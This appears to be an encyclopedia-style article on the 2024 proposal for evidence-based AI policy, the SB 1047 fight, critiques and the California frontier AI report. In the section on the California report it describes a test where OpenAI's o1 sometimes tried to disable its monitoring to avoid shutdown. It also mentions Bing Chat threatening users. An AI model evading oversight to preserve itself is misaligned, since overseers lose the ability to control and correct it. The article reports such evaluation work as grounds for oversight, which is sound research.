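# "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy": The 2024 Proposal, Its Critics and Its Influence

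## The September 2024 proposal and what it asked for

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* is a short proposal on how governments should make policy for artificial intelligence (AI) while experts disagree about its risks. Seventeen academics, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it and dated it September 24, 2024. They wanted governments to have strong evidence of a risk, supplied by research and disclosure, before passing strong laws against it. They also proposed a "blueprint" in which experts would agree in advance on which policy should follow from which finding. The text first appeared as a post on the website Understanding AI Safety. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) revised it for the journal Science as *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*.

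### The dispute over SB 1047

"A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" was written during a fight over a California bill, SB 1047, and its first paragraph cites that fight as a sign that the field had no agreed evidence on which to base policy. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced the bill, and both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. It covered frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It used a compute threshold to identify them, applying to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

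The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, ensure that it could be shut down completely, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A violation that led to death, injury or property damage could have cost them up to 10% of the price of the computing power used for training.

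Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. They predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than harmful uses, would slow innovation in California (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024). Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after amendments and said that serious misuse might be one to three years away. Some employees of leading AI firms went further than their companies and signed a statement supporting the bill (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). Senator Wiener called it a "light touch" measure that put the companies' own voluntary promises into law, according to a press release from his office.

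Academics also disagreed publicly. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, soon to be one of the seventeen, attacked the bill in Fortune on August 6. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) called the threshold arbitrary and argued that the shutdown requirement would deter anyone who builds on open models, whose internal parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, answered her in the same magazine nine days later. In *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) pointed out that the shutdown requirement applied only to models still under the developer's control.

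Both camps acknowledged that the evidence was weak. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but argued that they were probable and serious enough to justify safety testing. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, opposed the bill. They wrote that the standards and tests it relied on were underdeveloped, so there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". The two sides disagreed about how a legislature should act on thin evidence, the question that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, written by seventeen authors, took up.

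Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, five days after the date on the proposal. Newsom (2024) wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill classified models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Fortune (2024) reported that he also proposed a task force of researchers, led by Li, to develop guardrails for future legislation. The similar language does not prove that the proposal influenced him, since opponents of the bill had been demanding evidence since August.

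### The authors and their central claim

The seventeen came from ten institutions. Most were computer scientists, though the group included the legal scholar Daniel Ho and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Li and Ion Stoica of Berkeley had both campaigned against SB 1047. Stoica was the first signatory of an *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto the bill and said regulation should be "grounded in evidence". Some of the seventeen had ties to AI companies, which critics later brought up.

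Song, however, co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Science published in May 2024. The paper warned that society could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It called for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. It also called for developers to be required to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

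The central claim of the September proposal, by Bommasani and colleagues, is that if policymakers "pursue highly committal policy", "the evidence of the associated AI risks should ...". An evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence of a risk must be before a government adopts a policy against it. The proposal seems to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the strong law. The Science paper puts it on whoever wants to build the powerful system, so the two rules give opposite results when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

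The claim covers only "highly committal" policy, a term the proposal does not define. It most naturally means policy that is costly to comply with or hard to reverse, such as a licensing regime or a ban. On that reading, a government could require companies to disclose information or report accidents on much weaker evidence. The proposal does not specify whether SB 1047 counted as highly committal, and the bill's supporters and opponents would have disagreed, since Wiener had called it light-touch and Li had called it overly restrictive. The proposal also does not specify how much evidence counts as "high".

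### The five priorities

Most of the proposal is about how to get better evidence. It starts with research into AI's risks, including discrimination, scams, misinformation, cyberattacks, environmental damage, biological weapons and "extreme risks". The authors wanted public and private money to fund studies of all of these, and they wanted the studies to measure what AI adds to existing dangers.

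Their second priority, transparency, comes closest to a call for legislation. They wrote that requiring developers of advanced models to disclose information would make risk easier to analyze, and that a registry of capable models might also help. Companies might report a model's size, a summary of its training data, its test results, and incidents such as theft of its weights. The authors left open how much of this should go to the public and how much only to governments or trusted third parties.

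The proposal also left open which models such rules should cover. It criticized the compute thresholds in the 2023 US executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, saying there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers". The criticism also applied to SB 1047, which had adapted its threshold from the executive order. It is a fair criticism, but the proposal suggested no better criterion, and a registry of "capable models" needs a cutoff too. The drafters of SB 1047 had partly anticipated the problem. Under the bill, a state agency would have revised the threshold every year from 2027 in light of the scientific literature.

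The proposal's third request was for early warning. It said that the models of 2024 might not have devastating consequences, but that much more powerful and risky ones were likely "in the near future". It therefore asked for two kinds of monitoring. Before release, developers or outside testers would probe a model for dangerous capabilities, partly by red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. After release, a reporting system would collect cases of real misuse, roughly as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Someone would also have to decide who receives the warnings.

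The fourth priority was technical defense. This meant new methods of building AI that offer more assurance of safety than existing ones, and stronger defenses in the rest of society, such as computer systems better secured against future attackers who have AI.

The last was to repair relations among the experts. The proposal described a field with one extreme calling for strong regulation against extreme risks and another calling for no regulation, and offered evidence-based policy as a third approach. Its authors hoped that joint research projects and respectful debate would narrow the gap. Their description of the field is somewhat flattering to their own position. Bengio and his fellow letter-writers feared extreme risks, but they backed a bill that they called the "bare minimum", which didn't require licensing or permission before training.

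### Marginal risk

"A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" called for all this risk research to measure marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. Suppose that scam messages succeed 2 times in 1,000 when criminals write them with existing tools, and 3 times in 1,000 when they use AI. The total risk with AI is 3 in 1,000, but the marginal risk is 1 in 1,000, because the other two victims would have lost their money anyway.

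The answer depends on whether one counts victims or only measures the success rate per message. If scammers send a million messages a year with or without AI, AI raises the number of victims from 2,000 to 3,000. If AI also makes messages so cheap that scammers send four million, the number rises to 12,000, an increase of 10,000. The success rate with AI is the same in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at that rate would miss most of the harm in the second case.

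The idea came from a paper seven months older, and seven of the seventeen had worked on it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were asking whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones or than older technology. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attacker.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
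3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could cope with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then tried the method on two cases, with different results. They judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable and hard to defend against for sexual images of real people made without consent.

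Kapoor and colleagues listed several of the method's gaps. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, which they called speculative. That omission matters more for the September proposal, because its list included "extreme risks" and it is hard to use search engines as a baseline for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

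SB 1047 already included the idea of marginal risk, because its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill's drafters and the seventeen authors agreed on that point, even if they disagreed about standards of proof.

### The blueprint and a worked example

The blueprint was meant to get around the disagreement by matching possible conditions, such as "specific model capabilities" or "specific demonstrated harms", to candidate policy responses. Experts who cannot agree on how likely a condition is might still agree on what to do if it arises. The proposal called for a series of meetings to work toward the blueprint through four milestones: a taxonomy of the ways AI could do harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and finally the blueprint itself. It set no dates for the milestones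 and made nobody responsible for them, and critics later called them vague.

The proposal includes no sample entry, so this one uses the invented scam figures. The condition is that AI makes scams markedly more successful than existing tools do. To measure this, a university laboratory sends simulated scams to consenting volunteers twice a year, using AI for half of the messages and only older tools for the rest. The threshold is one extra success per 1,000 messages. Once a test finds that difference, the actor, here the state's financial regulator, must carry out the response by ordering banks to hold large first-time transfers for 24 hours. Such a rule is a conditional, or if-then, response.

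Now take two legislators. One thinks there is a 5% chance that scams will cross the threshold, and the other thinks 60%. Suppose both accept that holding transfers would cost $40 million, would prevent $100 million of losses if the condition came true, and would prevent nothing otherwise. The tests cost $1 million. The expected net benefit of each policy then looks like this (all the figures are invented):

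| Policy | Legislator who says 5% | Legislator who says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold transfers from now on | −$35 million | +$20 million |
| Hold transfers only if a test crosses the threshold | +$2 million | +$35 million |
| The same conditional rule, but the hold starts late and prevents only $40 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |

They will never agree on the first policy. The second is worthwhile for both, without either having to change the other's mind about the future, because they bear the $40 million cost only in the case where both think it is worth bearing. For the skeptic, that case has a 5% chance and a net gain of $60 million, so the expected gain is $3 million, or $2 million after paying $1 million for the tests.

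That is the best case for the blueprint, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the legislators accept the same threshold, which they may not do even after seeing the test results. To have an 80% chance of telling 3 successes in 1,000 from 2 at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs about 39,000 messages in each half of the test. Even then, a measured excess of 1 in 1,000 is consistent with a true excess of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 in 1,000. The skeptic could insist that the whole range lie above the threshold, while the other legislator would act on the best estimate. They would then be repeating their argument about the evidentiary standard, this time over the wording of the rule.

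The other assumption is that the regulator can act in time. The bottom row of the table shows the case where the regulator needs months to issue its order and the scammers need only weeks to switch to AI. The conditional rule then has negative value for both legislators, so the worried one goes back to wanting transfer holds from the start, and the skeptic goes back to wanting none. A late response to scams still saves some of the money, but a late response to a biological weapon might save nothing, so a rule that waits for a demonstrated harm is of little use there.

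A rule can take effect earlier if it is triggered by a capability found in testing, and the proposal's early-warning priority was meant to give society that extra time. But Bengio and colleagues had cautioned in Science that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They advised leaving large safety margins, which in practice means acting on weaker evidence.

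### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Eleven days before the proposal's date, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published a much more detailed version of the same idea. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) described promises that if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Song's co-authors on the Science paper had also asked companies for "if-then" commitments, so the idea was circulating among people with quite different views of SB 1047.

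Unlike the seventeen, Karnofsky worked through one case in detail. His condition, or tripwire, was a model whose coaching could give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagined the novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer with such a model could deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not store it that securely should not keep the model at all. Because tests are imprecise, he suggested a buffer, so that the protections start when a model comes near the tripwire. The buffer would help with the delay that makes the scam rule fail, but it would also cause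 some false alarms.

Karnofsky argued that people could agree on this for the same reason they could agree on the blueprint. Those who expect the capability soon would get protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive would have to accept little more than the tests. Unlike the blueprint, his proposal began with voluntary promises by companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks of this type, and sixteen companies had said they would have similar ones by early 2025. He did not think voluntary promises would be enough in the long run. He thought regulation could follow once practice had matured, possibly in about two years. In December, Karnofsky (2024) sketched candidate tripwires.

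The blueprint was addressed to policymakers from the start, and its conditions could be harms that had already happened as well as capabilities. It also covered a much wider range of risks. Karnofsky wrote that if-then commitments suit dangers that someone can prevent in advance, and that risks which build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting. Scams are a risk of the second kind, as are discrimination and misinformation, which are both on the paper's list.

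## How safety researchers and industry responded

The fullest critique of "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" came in February 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Krueger of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, argued that a government that insists on strong evidence before it regulates can make that evidence harder to get (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). They were on good terms with the proposal's lead authors. They thanked Song and Bommasani for discussions, and Krueger had co-written the Science paper on extreme risks with Song. By February 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, was also using the language of evidence for its own purposes.

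### Whether the milestones were too vague

Casper and colleagues called the proposal's four milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague". They wrote that nobody could tell when a milestone had been reached, and that existing work arguably reached them already. For the first, a taxonomy of risks, they cited the AI Risk Repository, a database that predates the proposal and classifies risks discussed in the research literature. For the second, they listed existing studies of particular risks. They said the last two, a taxonomy of policies and the blueprint, described how governments regulate anyway.

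The objection is fair for the first three milestones but less so for the blueprint. The blueprint's conditional responses set it apart from a bill like SB 1047, but the critique does not address them.

The critique makes a better complaint in a footnote, that the proposal called for a registry, red teaming, incident reporting and monitoring but gave regulators no particular role in any of them. The text supports this complaint. For example, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that an early-warning mechanism "should enable adverse event reporting" but didn't say whether developers would have to report anything.

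### Skewed evidence

The critique's larger argument is that the evidence about AI is skewed, so policymakers who follow it will systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the decisions that led to the behavior, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident.

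Some harms are much easier to measure than others. A laboratory can check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group and train it to stop. Subtler prejudices in the model's word choices survive that training and are harder to find. Standard tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found many tests of harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

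A disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, in 1986. Taken alone, nine successes in nine flights cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level, so the clean record was only weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Casper and colleagues also doubted that the researchers were independent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier study found that most academic computer scientists had worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

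All this is a good reason to distrust the existing evidence, but it does not show which risks people underrate. "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" had also partly allowed for this problem by calling for research on a deliberately wide range of risks, including extreme ones.

### Delay and undisclosed company ties

Casper and colleagues saw a precedent in the campaigns against rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. In each case, they wrote, industry promoted biased science and told the public that the evidence was too thin to act on. They printed three quotations with the subject blacked out and invited readers to guess the sources, which were a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote against SB 1047.

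The tobacco and AI quotations sound alike, but people also ask for more evidence when there isn't much. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody had a comparable finding about AI and mass casualties in 2024. Casper and colleagues themselves warned against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp. The comparison fits "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" especially badly, since its seventeen authors wanted companies to disclose more.

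The critique's charge about conflicts of interest was more specific. Five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and the proposal did not mention them:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of World Labs
- Joelle Pineau, vice president of AI research at Meta
- Gaël Varoquaux, co-founder of :probabl
- Ion Stoica, co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale
- Percy Liang, co-founder of Together AI

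The proposal gave only academic affiliations, so Pineau appeared as a member of McGill University. In October 2024 the authors added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the piece expressed their personal views. It did not name those authors or the companies. Casper and colleagues said this failed to meet standards for ethical disclosure and called the ties "conveniently hidden".

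The omission mattered because a legislator could have read the proposal without learning that one author was an executive at Meta, which had opposed SB 1047. Calling the ties "hidden" goes too far, though, because these jobs were public knowledge and Casper and colleagues gave no evidence that anyone meant to conceal them. The ties also don't refute the proposal's argument. Twelve authors faced no such charge, and transparency requirements would have created work for Meta as well as its competitors.

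### Casado's stricter condition

Casper and colleagues worried that arguments like the proposal's "could be misused" to block policy. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a prominent opponent of SB 1047, had already used a similar argument against new regulation. On December 10, 2024, he appeared with Song at a Fortune conference and said that as a venture capitalist he was biased and "should not drive the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). Song complained of "a madness about AI regulation". She counted 120 federal proposals in a year and another 600 in 45 states, many of them rushed. She also argued for transparency and for monitoring AI after its release.

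Four days later, Fortune published Casado's own essay, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He credited the approach to "a number of the top AI academics", probably meaning the seventeen or some of them. He thought the discussion of marginal risk had so far rested on hypotheticals. He recalled that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, and that much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He said he had seen no meaningful example of deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images) swaying the 2024 presidential election.

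"A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" calls for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. Casado's condition is much stricter, because he wanted marginal risk to be understood before any new kind of AI regulation. The paper also proposes transparency requirements to help supply the evidence, whereas he asked only for research. Companies hold many of the records that such research needs, including logs of how people misuse their models. If no law requires companies to share those records, his condition could remain unmet however large the risk is.

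Casado also changed the meaning of marginal risk. "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" used the term for an amount of added harm, whereas Casado defined it as "a new class of risk" that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI doubled the number of successful scams, the increase would count as marginal risk in the proposal's sense. It might not in Casado's, because fraud is an old crime with laws against it.

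Those laws are the strongest part of his case. Fraud and hacking are illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, so a government without an AI law still has ways to punish misuse. His factual claim is weaker, because the sexual images that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had studied were already a real harm, and years of safe use are little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger showed.

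Andreessen Horowitz embraced the proposal's language. In its podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, the firm argues for "evidence-based, technology-neutral policy", meaning rules on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence businesses offer when the US government asks for it. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues concluded that this "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they described as a potential delaying tactic.

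Their numbers give that conclusion only modest support. The business group included every kind of company that commented, whether or not it had called for evidence-based policy. Trade associations, which often represent companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as the companies themselves. Counting citations also doesn't measure how good the evidence was. The study does count against the common fear that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical literature.

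### Process and substantive regulation

In their critique, Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, including what they must document. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argued that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they considered it a reason to adopt process rules, because a government that knows little about a risk has more to gain from making companies report on it.

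SB 1047 had process rules, which required safety protocols, audits and incident reports, and a substantive rule, which banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis was therefore a reasonable objection to the ban but a poor objection to incident reporting.

The distinction also bears on the seventeen's objection to compute thresholds, which led them to ask for more rigorous studies. A badly chosen threshold that triggers a ban can keep a harmless model off the market, whereas one that triggers registration makes some companies file unnecessary paperwork, a burden that Casper and colleagues considered negligible compared with the risks. The seventeen did not make this distinction, and they raised the objection while discussing transparency requirements, where a bad threshold does the least damage. In effect, they were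 asking for studies before rules that would have supplied some of the data for those studies. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on policy that generates evidence.

### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are serious. They then checked which ones seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. In the table, "part" means a partial measure and an asterisk means the measure was only proposed.

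| Measure | Brazil | Canada | China | EU | South Korea | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Part* | Yes | Part* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of frontier models | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part* |
| Documents on intended use and basic facts such as size | Part* | No | Part | Yes | Part | No | No |
| Internal risk assessments | Yes* | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No |
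| Independent risk assessments | No | No | Part | Part | Part | No | No |
| Reports on plans to reduce risks | Part* | No | Part | Yes | Part | No | No |
| Monitoring reports after release | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Documents on security | No | No | Part | Yes | No | No | No |
| Documents on computing resources | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Part* |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | Yes* | No | No | Part | No | No | No |
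| Access to documents (redacted for the public) | No | No | Part | Part | Part | No | No |
| Courts may compare developers' documents | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes* | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The European Union had nine of the measures in full and five in part. Canada, the UK and the US had none in force except their institutes, and President Trump had put the US institute in doubt in January by repealing the previous administration's AI order. The gap mattered most in the US, where most of the leading developers were based.

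Most of the measures are less demanding than SB 1047 was. In place of the bill's shutdown requirement, for instance, Casper and colleagues would only make developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure. Allowing courts to compare the documents is a stronger measure, because a developer whose precautions looked worse than its competitors' would be more likely to lose a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues wanted this to give every developer a reason to keep up with the most careful one. They pointed out that without a legal duty to document dangers, companies have a reason to keep them out of writing, and quoted legal advice warning companies that such documents can help an opponent in court. Their solution could still fail if lawyers draft the required documents to reveal as little as possible.

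They answered two objections. The first was that the measures would burden developers. They replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Those promises are little evidence of how heavy the burden would be for a smaller company that builds a frontier model. The second objection was that disclosure would lead to stricter laws. They replied that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to mean. Anyone who asks for evidence before regulation would find this reply hard to fault.

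### The case against acting on speculative estimates

Substantive rules against extreme risks need a different defense, because their supporters often rely on estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), one of whom also co-wrote the proposal, had criticized those estimates two months before it appeared, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

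One way to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Their median was 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

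Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculated that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to identify the better one with 95% confidence. In their calculation, the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far too many for a real tournament.

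Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI development because of estimates of existential risk, since a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favored policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied beneath their essay that, given the uncertainty, policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader had a point, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

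In April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) recommended "evidence-seeking policies", citing Casper and colleagues. It also supported transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and mandatory reports of harm. Narayanan, one of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 proposal, now backed several of the definite duties that it had lacked.

Kapoor and Narayanan still opposed licensing and bans on open models, partly because they expected AI to spread slowly through the economy, with people remaining in control. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputed that the spread would be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan again asked for stronger justification before governments restrict AI because of anticipated harm in their 2026 paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They noted that both sides already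 agreed on transparency, auditing and safe harbors (legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith), but that the federal government had yet to take concrete action on any of them.

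## The California report and the 2025 article in Science

Five of the seventeen authors soon developed their argument further in advising California's government. On September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to help the state design guardrails for generative AI. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) described the task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Li was one of the seventeen authors. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had just published Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments. Chayes was a dean at Berkeley.

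The three co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft in early 2025 and a final report by summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). The draft came out on March 18, 2025, and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17. Bommasani and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, and Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisors. Experts from both sides of the debate over SB 1047 reviewed the draft, including Ion Stoica, who opposed the bill, and Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who supported it.

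The California report's reference list omits the 2024 proposal but includes the article in Science, then unpublished (entry 16), and the critique by Casper and colleagues (entry 31). The working group cited both in recommending policies that generate evidence. By June 2025, then, the proposal's lead author was citing its main critics in support of an idea they now shared.

### Evidence beyond observed harm

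The 2024 proposal called for strong evidence without defining evidence. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues defined it broadly, as "systematic analysis that pays careful attention to emerging scientific knowledge" and to the wider context. This definition includes predictions, simulations and historical cases as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

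The harm from a nuclear explosion is easier to predict than the harm from AI, because physicists have a reliable theory of nuclear explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor had denied that any comparable theory exists for human extinction caused by AI. The working group's example from the energy industry is more like the case of AI. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. If governments had seen those models, they could have used them long before most of the damage occurred.

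For AI, the working group drew on adversarial tests, in which researchers put a model in a situation designed to bring out bad behavior. In one test, researchers led OpenAI's o1 model to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. The working group thought that none of these results was likely to show an immediate risk, but treated them as a reason for outside oversight, including of models that companies use only internally.

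The group also kept the idea of marginal risk and told policymakers to center their thinking on it. The idea had been hard to apply to loss of control, which has no obvious baseline. The group called such risks unique to AI, and if they are, the baseline is zero and all of the risk is marginal.

Its historical cases are less convincing. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet in a day. Researchers had warned of weak security years earlier, but by then the weak designs were hard to replace. The tobacco companies hid their own research on smoking, and in 1966 regulators settled for a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The people who warned about internet security, smoking and climate change all turned out to be right, so these cases show that a forecast can be good evidence, but not how often forecasts of this kind come true.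 A legislator who hears a warning about AI doesn't know whether it is like these or like the warnings about GPT-2 that Casado recalled.

The working group was more specific about how to get evidence. It started from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness. In 2024, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. The group recommended that governments require companies to publish information about their systems, and identified areas where disclosure was poor, such as safety practices, security and testing before release. It suggested that whistleblower protections might cover employees who report a breach of their company's safety policy, even if no law was broken.

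The California report favored an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable harms would start narrow so that trivial reports don't obscure serious ones. This gave regulators the definite role that Casper and colleagues had found lacking in the 2024 proposal. The working group did not endorse any bill. Its three co-leads issued a joint statement when Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law, a year after the veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

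### The evidence dilemma

The working group justified these measures with the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report of 2025, a review of the science by 96 experts led by Bengio. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all, for instance if AI capabilities leap suddenly.

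Policies that generate evidence ease the dilemma by making a timely warning more likely. The invented scam figures from the blueprint example show how much this can matter. In that example, the legislator who saw a 60% chance that AI would make scams markedly more successful valued acting at once at $20 million. If AI did have that effect, a timely order would gain $60 million and a late one would gain nothing. The tests would cost $1 million either way.

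If there is only a 50% chance that the tests give a warning in time, waiting for them is worth $17 million to her (0.6 × 0.5 × $60 million, minus the $1 million), and she would rather act now. If the chance is 90%, waiting is worth about $31 million and she would rather wait. Her skeptical colleague prefers waiting in either case. Faster evidence can therefore lead the two to agree on a policy while they still disagree about the risk, but not when the danger appears too suddenly for any test to catch.

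### Comments on the March draft

The public had until April 8 to comment on the draft, CalMatters (2025) reported. The working group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The group summarized the comments without naming anyone, but some organizations published the comments they had sent.

Some commenters objected to the comparison of AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They wrote that AI companies are more cooperative, since they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and release model weights. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. They added that "only time" would show whether the companies' public declarations were matched by real accountability.

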